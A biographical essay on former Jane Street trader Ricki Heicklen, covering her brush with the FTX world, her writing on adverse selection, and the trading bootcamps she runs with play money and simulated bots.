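# Ricki Heicklen: trader, trading teacher and event organizer

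## Jane Street, FTX and the move into effective altruism, to 2022

Ricki Heicklen is a former quantitative trader at the trading firm Jane Street Capital who now teaches trading. Quantitative traders buy and sell financial products based on numerical models, usually for their firm's own account. Heicklen runs a company called Arbor, which holds short, full-time bootcamps where students trade against one another with play money. The page for Arbor Summer Camp's *Trading Bootcamp* lists her as one of three instructors. She also writes, mostly about adverse selection, a term she uses broadly to mean that the trades you get to make tend to be worse than they looked, because others passed them up or chose the other side. *Adverse Selection*, her sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea from markets to social life in general. The rest of her public work is organizing events, including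 puzzle hunts.

### Princeton and Jane Street

Heicklen studied computer science at Princeton, focusing on theory, and interned at Jane Street the summer before her final year. She started there full time straight after graduating. She told Patrick McKenzie in *How the Smart Money teaches trading with Ricki Heicklen*, the first episode of his podcast *Complex Systems*, that she traded US equities (shares in American companies) at the firm for two and a half years. She decided to leave in January 2022, so she must have started around mid-2019.

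Heicklen describes this as an ordinary way into trading. The typical new trader comes from a well-known university, has spent a lot of time on mathematical puzzles, and is comfortable with probability and expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. Many know little about economics or finance when they arrive. The firms teach them this, and Heicklen thinks they have to, because there is almost nowhere else to learn to trade well.

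She liked trading but liked teaching it much more. The summer internship program was her favorite part of the job "by far", and she contrasts its interactive teaching with the lectures she had just left behind.

### What an equities trader does

Much of the trading in shares runs through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (offers). Heicklen explains it with an invented stock, Shmapple, because students who hear the name of a real company start to object that its shares don't behave like that. Her Shmapple book has three orders on each side:

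| Bids (to buy) | Offers (to sell) |
|---|---|
| $101 | $105 |
| $100 | $106 |
| $99 | $107 |

The exchange ranks orders by price, then by time of arrival. The best bid is $101 and the best offer is $105. The $4 gap between them is the spread. Nothing trades while the book stays like this, because no buyer will pay more than $101 and no seller will accept less than $105.

Whoever wants to trade immediately pays the spread. The midpoint, $103, is a reasonable first guess at what Shmapple is worth. A buyer in a hurry has to take the $105 offer, paying $2 more than that guess, while a seller in a hurry has to accept $101 and gets $2 less. A more patient buyer can bid $102 and wait, but a seller may never come. Heicklen makes the same calculation for two other order books. Trading at once costs about 50 cents a share when the bid is $100 and the offer is $101, and about $50 when the offer is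 $200. This is why traders read a narrow spread as a sign of liquidity, the ability to trade promptly without giving up much on the price.

Quantitative trading firms often receive that payment. Suppose many people want to buy Shmapple on Monday and many want to sell it on Tuesday. A firm can sell to the first group at a somewhat high price and buy the shares back from the second group at a lower one. In between, it holds a position it doesn't particularly want, and news could move the price against it. The firm earns the difference between the two prices for bearing that risk.

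A firm like this may know very little about Shmapple's business, so anyone who has studied the company's earnings report can beat it on that stock. Heicklen answers that the firm trades many stocks and looks for patterns that hold across all of them, so it can lose to the Shmapple expert and still make money overall. But when the firm bids $101, it still buys from people willing to sell at that price, some of whom know something it doesn't. Heicklen says that a trade in a purely financial market means "I think you're wrong."

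McKenzie qualifies this in a note to the transcript, saying that many households buy shares every month to save for retirement and have hardly any opinion about the price. A firm can quote better prices when it expects customers like these than when it expects experts.

On the first day of class, Heicklen asks her students what price a trade happens at when the order book holds a bid for $100 and somebody enters an order to sell at $95. Some say the midpoint, $97.50, because that splits the gain evenly. Others say $95, the most recent price anyone named. Most beginners are surprised to learn that in US equities the answer is $100, the price of the order that was already there.

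The $95 is only the lowest price the seller will accept. Suppose the book holds bids for one share each at $100, $99.50 and $99, and a seller has three shares to sell and would go as low as $95. If every trade happened at the incoming order's price, a careful seller would have to read the book first and then enter three separate orders, one to match each bid. Because trades actually happen at the price of the existing bids, a single order to sell three shares at $95 or better brings in $298.50, rather than the $285 from three sales at $95. The buyers pay what they bid. An exchange with this rule attracts people who want to state their limit once and have the exchange handle the rest.

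### Effective altruism, the rationalists and FTX

Heicklen then moved into effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. EA Talks, a podcast made up largely of recordings from the movement's conferences, lists donations, career choices and volunteer projects as ways to do this, and gives causes ranging from global health and animal welfare to pandemics and AI safety. One branch of the movement works on existential risk, the danger of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Heicklen has described her life as "oriented around the reduction of existential risk".

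The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism but is distinct from it. It consists of the people and events around LessWrong, who share an interest in reasoning well and often in the risks from artificial intelligence. Heicklen publishes on LessWrong, and many of her later students and collaborators come from the community.

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded cryptocurrency on its own behalf. The two companies were supposed to be separate, but they shared staff, offices and often money. Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, later Alameda's chief executive, had both traded at Jane Street, Heicklen's old firm. Ellison got a job there in September 2016, according to Fortune (2022). Heicklen probably worked with neither of them, since Bankman-Fried was already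 running Alameda by April 2018, when his whole management team and half of his employees left.

Bankman-Fried was also briefly one of effective altruism's largest funders. He gave through the FTX Foundation, which launched a grant-making arm called the Future Fund in February 2022, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. On November 11 that year, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team announced their resignation. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda, and in 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

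### The job in the Bahamas

Heicklen nearly worked at the center of this. She told the story in Asterisk magazine, which published her review of *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried. She wrote the account after his conviction and is the only witness to most of what it describes. She does not name the firm that hired her, so its side is missing.

In January 2022 she decided to leave Jane Street, move to the Bahamas and work as a generalist at a new crypto firm that Bankman-Fried had funded. The firm, which she calls a crypto hedge fund, was neither FTX nor Alameda. She expected to earn about ten times what she had been earning, and possibly far more later.

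She then talked to a family friend, a lawyer who knew financial fraud well and was alarmed by several details of the job. Heicklen does not say which details, but elsewhere in the essay she mentions a Wall Street lawyer friend, apparently the same person, who had spent years on lawsuits over Bernie Madoff's investment fraud and others like it. This friend had no precise model of what might be wrong at the crypto firm, only a sense of how frauds tend to go. Another friend, who was homeless, heard about the job and immediately said that the people involved were certainly committing fraud. When Heicklen looked into getting a Bahamian work visa, which was a slow process, a trader advised her not to bother because the government was so eager for crypto money that it would overlook the lack of one.

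She drew on her conversations with the lawyer to list a few dozen questions to settle before she committed herself. She sent the list to her new employers, expecting them to find it useful. A few hours later they told her not to come to work the next day.

The firm gave two reasons. One was that her skills didn't match what it needed. Heicklen agrees, since she had only ever been a trader and lacked the operations experience and knowledge of the field that the role required. The other was that she and her employers disagreed about how formal the firm's plans had to be, as they wanted to be closer to "move fast and break things."

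It is unclear how much the questions contributed to the dismissal. The firm could have been right about her skills and still have acted that day because of the list, and the few hours between the list and the dismissal make a connection likely. Heicklen treats a dismissal of this kind as evidence of a hidden problem, and she develops that argument in the rest of the review. But her essay contains no evidence that this firm broke the law. She had already said yes, and she counts the lawyer, the list and the dismissal as three strokes of luck rather than credit her own judgment.

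The essay is also a little unclear about whether Heicklen had started the job. Her mention of questions to answer "before committing" suggests that she had not quite begun, but she also describes being told not to come in the next day. She says she was "briefly immersed" in the FTX world and remembers constant pressure there. Small decisions seemed to be worth millions of dollars, people responded to a good trade only by wondering why they hadn't done a better one, and the best opportunities looked as if they might vanish at any moment.

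### Back to Nassau

Heicklen stayed away from effective altruism for a few months after the dismissal, which she places around February 2022. The part of the movement she had encountered struck her as wasteful and superficial, and at the time she did not distinguish it from FTX.

By May she needed a job. She thought the quickest way to get a good one in effective altruism was to go to the Bahamas, where the money was. She flew to Nassau, and within two weeks of the trip she had a position at a new nonprofit funded by the FTX Foundation. She does not name the organization or her role.

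Heicklen writes that the job suited her perfectly, that she was well qualified for it, and that both she and the organization gained from her being there. Through it she met the community she now calls home. She also admits that she joined in freely and that the rewards on offer "likely compromised my epistemics and ethics", meaning her judgment of what was true and what was right. She had seen no concrete evidence of wrongdoing and only had a feeling that something was off. She asks whether she would have taken that feeling more seriously if she had had less to gain by ignoring it. She thinks the movement would have been better off with more of the people who did take it seriously and stayed away.

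The second decision is more telling. In January she knew little about Bankman-Fried's circle and had an outsider to warn her, but by May she had already lost one job there and disliked what she had seen, and she went back anyway. FTX collapsed six months later. The Reuters report summarized by ABI describes researchers who lost promised grants and others who were trying to return money before anyone could order them to. Heicklen does not say in her essay what happened to her nonprofit.

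### "Explore before exploit"

In July 2025 Heicklen told McKenzie, in *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen*, that she had gone through an "explore before exploit" phase in the years after Jane Street, trying different things for about three months each to find out what she was good at and enjoyed. The phrase comes from the study of decisions under uncertainty. Someone who faces several options of unknown value can sample them (exploring) or settle on the best one found so far (exploiting). It is usually better to do more of the exploring early, while there is still time to use what one learns.

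Only some of the projects are on record. She taught trading to high school students at a program called the Atlas Fellowship, at first without planning to make a business of it. The projects may also have included data science, which her author's note in Asterisk lists alongside quantitative trading and teaching, but without an employer or dates. By her own account, she was near the end of this phase in mid-2024, when the trading classes were about to become her main work.

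## Essays on FTX and adverse selection, 2023 to 2024

Heicklen's account of the Bahamas job appears in "Michael Lewis's Blind Side", her review of Lewis's book in the "Mistakes" issue of Asterisk. It is part of a longer argument about why people around Bankman-Fried made such bad mistakes. Lewis began his research in spring 2022, months before FTX collapsed, and admits that he noticed nothing wrong. Heicklen complains that he then had almost a year to ask himself why, but published the book without doing so.

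### Why nobody noticed

Part of her answer is ambiguity. Crypto law was patchy and contradictory, and a token's quoted price was a poor guide to its value. Bankman-Fried disliked job descriptions and organization charts, so employees who earned less than their colleagues often found out very late. He also talked in probabilities, which sounded rigorous but committed him to very little. When $4 million of the cryptocurrency Ripple went missing in Alameda's early days, he said there was an 80% chance it would turn up. Lewis repeated the number without asking where it came from. Heicklen thinks Lewis should have asked, and should have compared Bankman-Fried's estimates with what happened. A single estimate is hard to check, since something with an 80% chance still fails one time in five, but a few dozen would have shown whether his estimates were reliable.

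She has the same worry about her own cause, existential risk. The FTX Foundation paid for work on existential risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, but small changes in the chance of a global catastrophe are hard to measure, and some projects may have done harm. She argues that if the best use of money is hard to tell apart from a Ponzi scheme, the people spending it have to be especially suspicious of their reasons for spending it on themselves.

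The ambiguity mattered more because most people near FTX stood to gain by not clearing it up. By April 2022 Caroline Ellison wanted to leave Alameda, but she wrote that running it might have a very high expected value, and that she shouldn't consider quitting until she had spent a lot of time on the alternatives. She had very little time to do that. People outside the companies also had reasons to stay close to them. Bankman-Fried paid the television investor Kevin O'Leary $15 million for endorsements and a virtual lunch, and explained the choice by saying "he came to us."

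He took a similar approach to charity, saying that wasting a quarter of the money would be worth it if this tripled the effectiveness of the rest. Three quarters of the money at triple the effect would do 2.25 times as much good, but Heicklen objects that a donor known to waste money attracts people who want to take it.

Her last explanation is selection. After the collapse, observers wondered why nobody at FTX had asked for an auditor. Heicklen answers that some people did ask for such things, but they were much less likely to last until their third week, so they never saw the balance sheets or the code. Those who stayed after the 2018 walkout at Alameda, and those who joined later, were more trusting, less scrupulous or less well informed. The walkout is good evidence for this, although those people chose to leave. Her evidence that firms pushed people out is weaker, since it is mainly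 her own dismissal, which was from neither FTX nor Alameda.

Selection also affected Lewis's book, because the people who talked to him were often the naive or overconfident ones. Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, comes up 90 times, while Gabe Bankman-Fried, who ran the group in charge of his brother's political spending, comes up 14 times. Heicklen, borrowing an observation from McKenzie, adds that the professionals knew to stay out of the story. Lewis gives more than a chapter to Natalie Tien, FTX's inexperienced head of public relations, and one paragraph to the consulting firm that McKenzie thinks did much of the work.

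### The coin flips and the loans

Heicklen's most concrete criticism of Lewis concerns a story from Bankman-Fried's internship at Jane Street. The firm encouraged interns to bet with one another for real money, but capped each intern's losses at $100 a day. Bankman-Fried made a bet with another intern about the largest loss any intern would have that day. He made money if it was above $65, and the higher it was, the more he made. To push it up, he offered other interns $1 to flip a coin with him for nearly $100. He did this four times and won the first three flips. Lewis portrays him as a man who maximizes expected value and doesn't care whom he humiliates.

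The numbers don't support that. Suppose each flip was for $99. Winning $99 half the time and losing $99 half the time comes to zero on average, so after paying the other intern $1, Bankman-Fried was down $1 in expectation. The first flip was worth it, because it left somebody with a loss close to the $100 cap. If the side bet paid a dollar for every dollar above $65, he was now due about $35, and he couldn't get meaningfully more. Each of the other three flips gave away $1 and gained him nothing. (This assumes that the first loser wasn't going to win the money back later that day. If that was a real possibility, another flip had some value as insurance.)

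Bankman-Fried told Lewis that his managers thought "the second coin flip was already one too many", which he took to be about the other interns' feelings. But the second flip is also where the bad trades start. Heicklen says she wouldn't be surprised if the managers had pointed that out too and he hadn't listened. She credits the finance columnist Matt Levine with noticing the problem first.

Her other technical example is less convincing because it compares interest on a loan with a share of profits. Singh complained to Lewis that Alameda's early investors, who were effective altruists, charged 50% interest, like loan sharks. Heicklen answers that hedge fund investors normally keep 80% of the profits, since managers usually charge 2% of assets and 20% of profits. By that standard, 50% was generous to Alameda. But if a fund borrows $100 at 50% interest and makes $40, it owes the lender $50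 in interest, while an investor on the usual terms would get about $32 of the profit, before the 2% fee. Heicklen concedes that interest is due however the fund performs, and that no exact comparison is possible without details that Lewis leaves out. She makes a good case that Lewis should have looked into the terms, but not that they were generous.

### Advice for the next time

Heicklen ends the review with advice that she says is far from complete. She tells readers to notice when they are confused and to keep asking questions until they aren't. If the people they ask don't know the answer, she considers that a reason to find out more. She recommends getting commitments in writing and talking to somebody who doesn't share their incentives, preferably somebody from a very different background. She also advises them to choose surroundings that reward the behavior they want from themselves,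 because they probably won't resist the influence of those surroundings in the long run. She wants laws and corporate controls as well, since avoiding wrongdoing herself did nothing to prevent the harm.

Heicklen's advice to push for specifics draws on adverse selection. If an employer says that a job pays between $80,000 and $160,000 and refuses to narrow the range, the salary is probably near the bottom, because an employer planning to pay $150,000 would be happy to say so. Heicklen applies this reasoning to her own case: "If seeking clarification gets you fired, that's evidence of rot underneath." The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest firms do the same thing. A small, impatient company with nothing to hide might fire a new hire over a long list of questions, but a company that is hiding something has an additional reason to do it.

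### Trades you get to do

In March 2024 Heicklen published "Toward a Broader Conception of Adverse Selection" on LessWrong, the opening post of her sequence on the subject. She uses "trade" to mean any decision, agreement or exchange in a competitive setting. Her thesis, in its strong form, is that "conditional on getting to trade, your trade wasn't all that great", because the people who passed it up or took the other side may know something you don't. The trade may still be well worth doing.

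One of her examples is a choice between two diners, Alice's Restaurant and Bob's Burgers, which look the same from outside and have equally appealing menus. Alice's has no free table for the next hour but Bob's does, so you eat at Bob's, and the food is mediocre. Heicklen explains that bad restaurants are more likely to have open tables, so Bob's open table is a reason to think that Alice's is better. Bob's may still be better than going hungry. Next time you could make a reservation, or go when it's less busy.

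In the stock market example, a company called Widgets is rumored to be merging. Its shares will be worth $100 if the merger happens and nothing if it doesn't. In the past, 80% of rumored mergers have gone through, so you value a share at $80. You offer to buy at $79 and to sell at $81, expecting to make $1 on either trade.

You would make that dollar if people traded with you at random. But somebody who buys from you at $81 thinks the share is worth more than that. Perhaps this buyer has used different historical data and puts the chance of a merger at 85%. If you knew this, you would move your own estimate to somewhere between 80% and 85%, and the sale would look different:

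| Your new estimate | Value of a share | Expected result of selling at $81 |
|---|---|---|
| 80.1% | $80.10 | gain of $0.90 |
| 81% | $81.00 | zero |
| 82.5% | $82.50 | loss of $1.50 |
| 84.9% | $84.90 | loss of $3.90 |

The sale is worse than you expected in every row, but it loses money only if the buyer's opinion raises your estimate above 81%. You don't learn that opinion until the trade has happened, so Heicklen advises sending only orders you would still be happy with after finding out that somebody had accepted them. If somebody buys at $81, it makes sense to consider what they know before offering to sell more at the same price.

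Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. The winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. In Heicklen's town fair example, you think a wheelbarrow is worth about $200 and bid $180, for a 10% margin. The other bids are between $25 and $175. You win, then find the same wheelbarrow online for $120, so you overpaid by $60. If the others also took off 10%, their estimates ran from about $28 to $194, all below yours. They may instead have wanted bigger margins, in which case winning could still be profitable. Their lower bids probably reflect a bit of both.

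If you had correctly valued the wheelbarrow at $120 and bid $108, you would have made nothing, because somebody else would have won with a bid of $180. The same would be true if your estimate had been far too low. You therefore lose money when you are too optimistic, with no profit from your accurate estimates to offset it. Heicklen lists some exceptions, such as an auction with very few bidders, or one where you have good reason to trust your estimate much more than the other bidders' estimates.

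People can also use this reasoning to decide whether to compete at all. In one example, a trading firm holds a winner-takes-all juggling contest that costs $18 to enter. If everybody with a skill rating of at least 1600 enters, somebody rated exactly 1600 is no better than any opponent and should stay out. A cutoff of 1601 is therefore better, but once everybody adopts it, the same argument applies to people rated 1601. Whoever has the lowest cutoff is always making a mistake, unless they are happy to pay for the fun of juggling. Heicklen advises entrants to have some reason to believe that their own cutoff isn't the lowest.

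### Objections and replies

The essay drew a long argument on LessWrong. One critic wrote that ordinary purchases, such as a gallon of milk, leave the buyer better off, and that Heicklen had needed exotic situations to make her case. Heicklen replied that she had never said all trades were bad, only that they were worse than they seemed if you ignored adverse selection. She also disputed that her examples were exotic, saying that she regularly takes the subway.

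Other readers suggested a narrower version of the thesis that accounts for the milk example. A supermarket has plenty of milk and profits from selling it, so the reason you can buy some is clear. A deal is more suspicious when you compete for something scarce and win too easily, or when you can't see what the other side gains.

The same critic said that several of Heicklen's examples involve no hidden information. In one, the only empty car on a crowded train turns out to have broken air conditioning and a filthy floor, so you get the seat because nobody else wants it. This example does involve some hidden information, since the passengers who avoided the car probably know something that a person on the platform doesn't. The objection works better against her example of Thanksgiving leftovers, where the best dishes are gone because people have eaten them, and anybody can see what remains.

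Another commenter objected to the term "adverse selection", which economists often use for markets that become inefficient because some participants drop out. An insurer that can't tell risky customers from safe ones has to charge everybody an average price. Safe customers find this too expensive and leave, even though a fair price would have suited both them and the insurer. The commenter argued that Heicklen's examples lack this feature because people can see a warning sign, such as an empty restaurant, and adjust.

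At least one of her examples does come close. MoviePass sold unlimited cinema tickets for about $10 a month and paid the cinemas full price, about $9 a ticket. An average moviegoer, who goes five times a year, would pay $120 for $45 worth of tickets and has little reason to join. Subscribers start to save money at about 14 films a year, and the company starts to lose money on them at the same point. Some textbooks also define adverse selection broadly. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's economics textbook, in a section titled *Adverse Selection*, applies the term whenever an offer conveys negative information about what is being offered.

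A reader also objected that informed traders do profit, citing the investor Michael Burry from *The Big Short*, another of Lewis's books. Burry researched a software company called Avant! whose managers were on their way to prison. He bought shares at $12 and kept buying as they fell to $2, and a few months later another company took Avant! over at $22 a share. Had he assumed that the sellers knew better, he would have missed this profit. Heicklen accepts in her essay that a bidder with a much better estimate can make money, but she doesn't explain how to tell whether you are Burry or one of the people selling to him. When a reader asked how much worse to expect a trade to be, she pointed to the next post in the series.

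### Revisions and later posts

Heicklen revised the essay in response to the comments. She changed the original title, "Conditional on Getting to Trade, Your Trade Wasn't All That Great", because readers took her to mean that trades can't benefit both sides. She thanked Thomas Kwa, a LessWrong user, for suggesting the change. She also added an introduction, the two diners and an explanation of each example. She kept the opening joke about refusing to join any club that would have you as a member, which she attributes to "Marx", with a footnote specifying Groucho.

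She also refined her advice against market orders, which are orders to trade at the best available price, whatever it is. Readers of her blog replied that market orders are harmless for heavily traded shares, and that an order with a price limit can sit until bad news leads somebody to accept it. Heicklen clarified that she meant limit orders that the exchange cancels at once if nobody takes them. Even a limit of ten times the expected price protects you against the worst mistakes. She conceded that you can ask a friend to buy you a banana without naming a maximum price.

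LessWrong's moderators promoted the essay to their curated selection. The moderator who wrote the notice called it the best introduction to adverse selection they could think of, but warned that the concept can "serve as a semantic stopsign", a phrase that people use in place of further thought. The moderator wrote that reasoning about what other people know about you quickly becomes circular, and that they had often seen it lead to confident wrong conclusions. They excused this essay because it was mostly a list of examples, but wondered how the later posts would handle the problem.

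Heicklen planned six posts. After the examples in the first, she meant to cover what makes a setting more or less adverse, how to protect yourself, and how competitive and cooperative settings differ. In the fifth, she planned to argue that ambiguity hides bad behavior, as she had already said of FTX, and in the sixth, to discuss what happens when people optimize for a measure instead of what it is supposed to measure. Only the first post is on record, and in April 2026 the page for *Adverse Selection* still described the others as forthcoming.

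She doesn't seem to have filled the gap on her blog, Bayes Shammai. Reletter's directory page for the blog gives a total of 11 posts, including a supplement to the Asterisk review. The newest post shown there is a follow-up to her first podcast conversation with McKenzie, about her trading bootcamp.

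## Teaching people to trade, 2022 to 2026

The bootcamp that Heicklen wrote about in that last post grew out of free classes she had taught at the Atlas Fellowship to bright high schoolers with no background in finance. In July 2024 she told McKenzie that she had taught them for a couple of summers. These were probably 2022 and 2023, since she left Jane Street early in 2022. She based the course partly on her own trading experience and revised it according to what the students did and didn't pick up. The high school version ran for ten days, and she also had a two-day version.

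### From free classes to a company

The organizer of a week-long 2024 summer camp at Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus that hosts many rationalist and forecasting events, asked Heicklen to run a bootcamp there. McKenzie then invited her onto his new podcast. She was busy with a large puzzle hunt and agreed to both without much thought. At that point she had never charged anyone for a class. After the episode came out, listeners wrote to ask when the next bootcamp was and offered to pay. A year later she told McKenzie that the episode had launched Arbor.

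She ran her first paid bootcamp that August. Ticket prices followed a complicated exponential formula, which she doesn't explain and now advises against. Her customers, who wanted to learn quantitative trading, reasonably suspected that they were missing something about the formula. She switched to a flat price, which also simplified the accounts. Fractal Tech's *Quantitative Trading Bootcamp (MONDAY -> THURSDAY)* (2024), the event page for a four-day course in Brooklyn on September 2–5, lists a single price of $1,450.

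The next bootcamp on record ran at Lighthaven from Wednesday evening to Sunday night, November 6–10, so that local students only had to take two days off work. Heicklen described it in *Ricki Heicklen's Shortform* as a cross between the Jane Street internship, the forecasting festival Manifest and a summer camp color war, in which teams compete for days. Her LessWrong announcement, *Quantitative Trading Bootcamp [Nov 6-10]*, offered $150 off to people who had heard about the course there.

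By June 2025 she had run six paid bootcamps. The sixth was part of that year's summer camp at Lighthaven, where she taught with David Holt and Ross Rheingans-Yoo. It cost $2,500 for three days and an optional Friday morning, according to Arbor Summer Camp. That was more than twice as much per day as the Brooklyn course. Arbor was then holding a bootcamp about every six weeks.

### Trading before the rules

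Students start trading as soon as they arrive, before anyone has told them the schedule. Heicklen explains very little in advance and corrects people as they go. She thinks they remember a lesson much better after making the mistake themselves, and that play money lets them do so without going bankrupt.

Everyone starts the week with 2,000 clips, a play currency, and tries to finish with as many as possible. Students trade out loud at first and later on an electronic exchange, where they can also write bots to trade for them. On the last night they spend their clips at an auction called "provide your own liquidity", where students sell goods and services to each other.

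In the first market, the people in the room, usually about 12, trade a contract on their total number of siblings. It pays one clip per sibling. If the total is 5, somebody who bought at 4 makes one clip, and somebody who bought at 20 loses 15. Heicklen chose the subject because it has nothing to do with finance and because everybody starts with a little private information.

A typical student remembers a figure of about 2.3 children per household, subtracts one, and gets 1.3 siblings per person. For 12 people, that comes to 15.6, or about 16. A student who has four siblings has 2.7 more than the assumed average, and should raise the estimate to about 18.

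Traders can also learn from each other's trades. If Brent has bought the contract three times, he probably has more siblings than average, so the others should raise their estimates a little. They can't be sure, because Brent may know something about somebody else's family. Heicklen gave her own number of siblings in the 2024 interview, and some listeners who later came to the bootcamp made money from knowing it. McKenzie removed the number from the transcript in February 2025.

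Students tend to make one of two mistakes here. Some make an estimate at the start and never change it, whatever the other traders do. Others assume the market price already reflects what everybody knows, so they never trade on their own information, and the price never reflects it.

In the opening rounds, each person in turn must make a higher bid, make a lower offer or trade with an existing order. Heicklen calls this rule "Tighten or Trade". It makes sure that some trading happens. Real traders can always do nothing, and they often should in a market where one person's gain is another's loss.

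She then lets people trade freely and cancel their orders. To keep the market going, somebody flips a coin every minute and buys at the best offer if it lands heads, or sells at the best bid if it lands tails. Because this person trades at random, everybody wants to trade with them and has to improve their prices to be first in line.

### A seven on the board

About halfway through, students begin to write their numbers of siblings on the board, one at a time, while trading continues. If somebody writes a seven, most students gasp and try to work out how much they have just made or lost. Heicklen scolds them because they should first cancel all their open orders, even if they don't remember what the orders were. Because of adverse selection, other people will mostly accept the orders that the news has turned into mistakes.

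The next step is to trade in the direction of the news. A seven where people expected about one adds roughly six to the total, so if the spread is only one or two clips, buying at the offer is probably a good trade. Adding up the whole board first gives a better estimate, but the good trades will be gone by then.

Another of her examples shows why a large number alone isn't enough reason to buy. Joe has four siblings, which he knows is a lot, so he enters a bid just before he writes the number down. The others had guessed from his earlier buying that he had seven, so the four lowers their estimate of the total, and they are glad to sell to him.

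After trading ends, Heicklen shows what was wrong with the calculation that most of the class began with. She asks for a show of hands from people who grew up in households with five children, then four, and so on down to zero. Nobody raises a hand for zero, because nobody can grow up in a childless household, but those households still lower the average number of children per household. Large families are also more likely to be represented, because a family with five children can send five people to bootcamps.

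Her simplest illustration has equal numbers of one-child and two-child families. Ten of each have 30 children in total, 20 of whom have one sibling, so the average is two thirds of a sibling per child. Subtracting one from the average family size of 1.5 children gives only half a sibling. In a room of 12 people, that mistake lowers the estimated total number of siblings from 8 to 6.

Heicklen has never met anybody who could do the correction instantly for real families, but she doesn't think anyone needs to. Once you notice that most of the room is probably guessing too low, you can buy at the current offer and do the arithmetic later.

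So the best forecaster doesn't always make the most money. A student can also profit by judging how good others' estimates are and who is about to change their mind. In 2024 Heicklen added that a good estimate helps more in this game than in the stock market, because the contract pays the true number within the hour. A stock trader who buys and sells within minutes depends much more on what other people will pay.

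### Bots and characters

Later markets add automated traders, each with a name and a simple strategy. Mark, the market maker, keeps bids and offers at fixed distances from a central price, which rises when people buy from him and falls when they sell to him. Bob flips a coin to decide which price to trade at. A broker has a large order to complete for a client, and the students try to identify the broker's trades from their size and timing.

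Heicklen used to introduce all of these characters at once, without names, and the students were lost. Now she starts with a few characters and puts a name on every order, then hides the names once students know what each strategy looks like. Her main conclusion from a year of paid teaching is that instructors should probably make a game simpler, however simple it already seems to them. She also adjusts the markets to the class, making them unfriendly for reckless students and including more good trades for timid ones.

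Arbitrage, in the strict sense that Heicklen teaches, means buying and selling things that add up to the same thing at prices that guarantee a profit. Two teams, green and orange, race to finish the same crossword, and the class trades on the fastest time from each team and on the sum of the two. If green is trading at about 10, orange at 14 and the sum at 26, many students want to buy green and orange for 24 and sell the sum for 26. But those are only rough prices. Suppose the order books look like this:

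| Contract | Best bid | Best offer |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 9 | 11 |
| Orange | 13 | 15 |
| Sum | 25 | 27 |

Buying green and orange costs 26, and selling the sum brings in 25, so the trade loses a clip. Heicklen says she regularly gets the direction wrong herself when she teaches this. Trading the opposite of the intended arbitrage is common enough to have a name, "garbitrage".

Students who write arbitrage bots usually start by explaining why their code has to work. Heicklen prefers to test the bot by setting up a market where an arbitrage exists and turning it on. The bot usually fails, and nobody knows why. She then has the students write down what they expect it to do in a simpler market, enters the orders to create that market, and compares the result with the prediction. She also recommends running a new bot at a hundredth of its intended size. Students can use AI models to write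 the code, which had become a standard part of the course by 2025.

### McKenzie's insider

The 2024 interview includes a harder version of the game of working out who is who. It comes from Stockfighter, a programming game that McKenzie's former company Starfighter built around a fake stock exchange, and isn't part of Heicklen's course. In the last level, the player has to find the one bot out of 100 that gets the stock's true value 30 days before anybody else.

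McKenzie posed the problem to Heicklen, and after about 15 seconds she suggested looking for traders who regularly bought before good earnings news and sold before bad news, especially in the last few days. She would also check who traded the products that pay most for a correct guess, and whose profits jumped after the announcements. A clever insider might deliberately make a few bad trades to hide the pattern. McKenzie says fewer than 100 of the game's 50,000 players managed to apply any of these ideas.

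Everybody who solved the level had first found a security hole that revealed which account made each trade. Heicklen thought there might be another way, since a trader who always uses the same order size or trades at the same time of day can be recognized without a name. McKenzie, who had written the bot, realized this would have worked, because the insider bought in small, equal lots up to a fixed limit and then sold everything at once, for example ten purchases of 25 shares followed by one sale of 250.

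### The runaway bot

Heicklen doesn't plant bugs in her simulations, because enough occur by accident. The worst one she has described happened in November 2024, presumably at the Lighthaven bootcamp. A bot called Alice, which played a hedge fund, was supposed to buy 50 shares. Its code looked up the price needed to buy 50 shares, sent an order at that price, and repeated these steps without checking how many shares Alice already had. The bot therefore kept buying, 50 shares at a time, at whatever price that took.

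The instructors were slow to notice because they didn't always have the relevant charts on screen. Only the person who had written the code knew how to stop it, and he was busy talking to a team of students. It took three people to find him and get him back to the computer. By then about 75,000 clips had leaked to the students, far more than the course usually gives away and about as many as 37 students start with, at 2,000 each.

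Afterwards Heicklen told the class about Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, when faulty software flooded the market with orders. She thinks the students also learned from their own confusion. When prices make no sense, they tend to suspect that they have misunderstood the rules or that somebody has extreme private information, and very rarely that the exchange is broken.

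Her main lesson was to limit what any one program can lose. If a strategy should never lose more than 500 clips, it can trade from an account that holds only 1,000. With that limit, Alice would have cost the exchange at most 1,000 clips, whatever was wrong with the code. Separate accounts for separate strategies also show which ones are making money. Many student teams can't say whether they have gained or lost clips in the past five minutes, and Heicklen would prefer they have a crude bot with a clear display than a sophisticated one whose results they can't read.

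She also wants people to be willing to turn everything off. They hesitate because of the work they have put in, and real firms may have promised to keep trading, but she considers the harm from stopping small compared with the risk of ruin.

She now has students set up their screens and then swap seats with a partner, so that more than one person can run each system. They get 90 seconds to explain what is on the screen, then have to stay silent while the partner trades for ten minutes. A student who concludes that the partner was stupid has missed the point, because somebody will eventually be ill or in the bathroom and the team will need a setup that others can use.

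### Guessing separately

Heicklen applies the same idea to estimates. The first person to name a number tends to pull everybody else toward it, so at Arbor, somebody about to give an estimate waits ten seconds while everybody makes their own guess. They then all share their guesses and normally use the median. Most of the time the guesses are within 50% of one another, and any of them would do. When they differ by a factor of ten or more, the group stops to find out why.

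McKenzie objected that if four people always agree, one of them could be doing something more useful. Heicklen agreed that there is a trade-off but said she almost always sees people duplicate too little work. Students who are used to being right think it is a waste of time to calculate something a teammate is already calculating.

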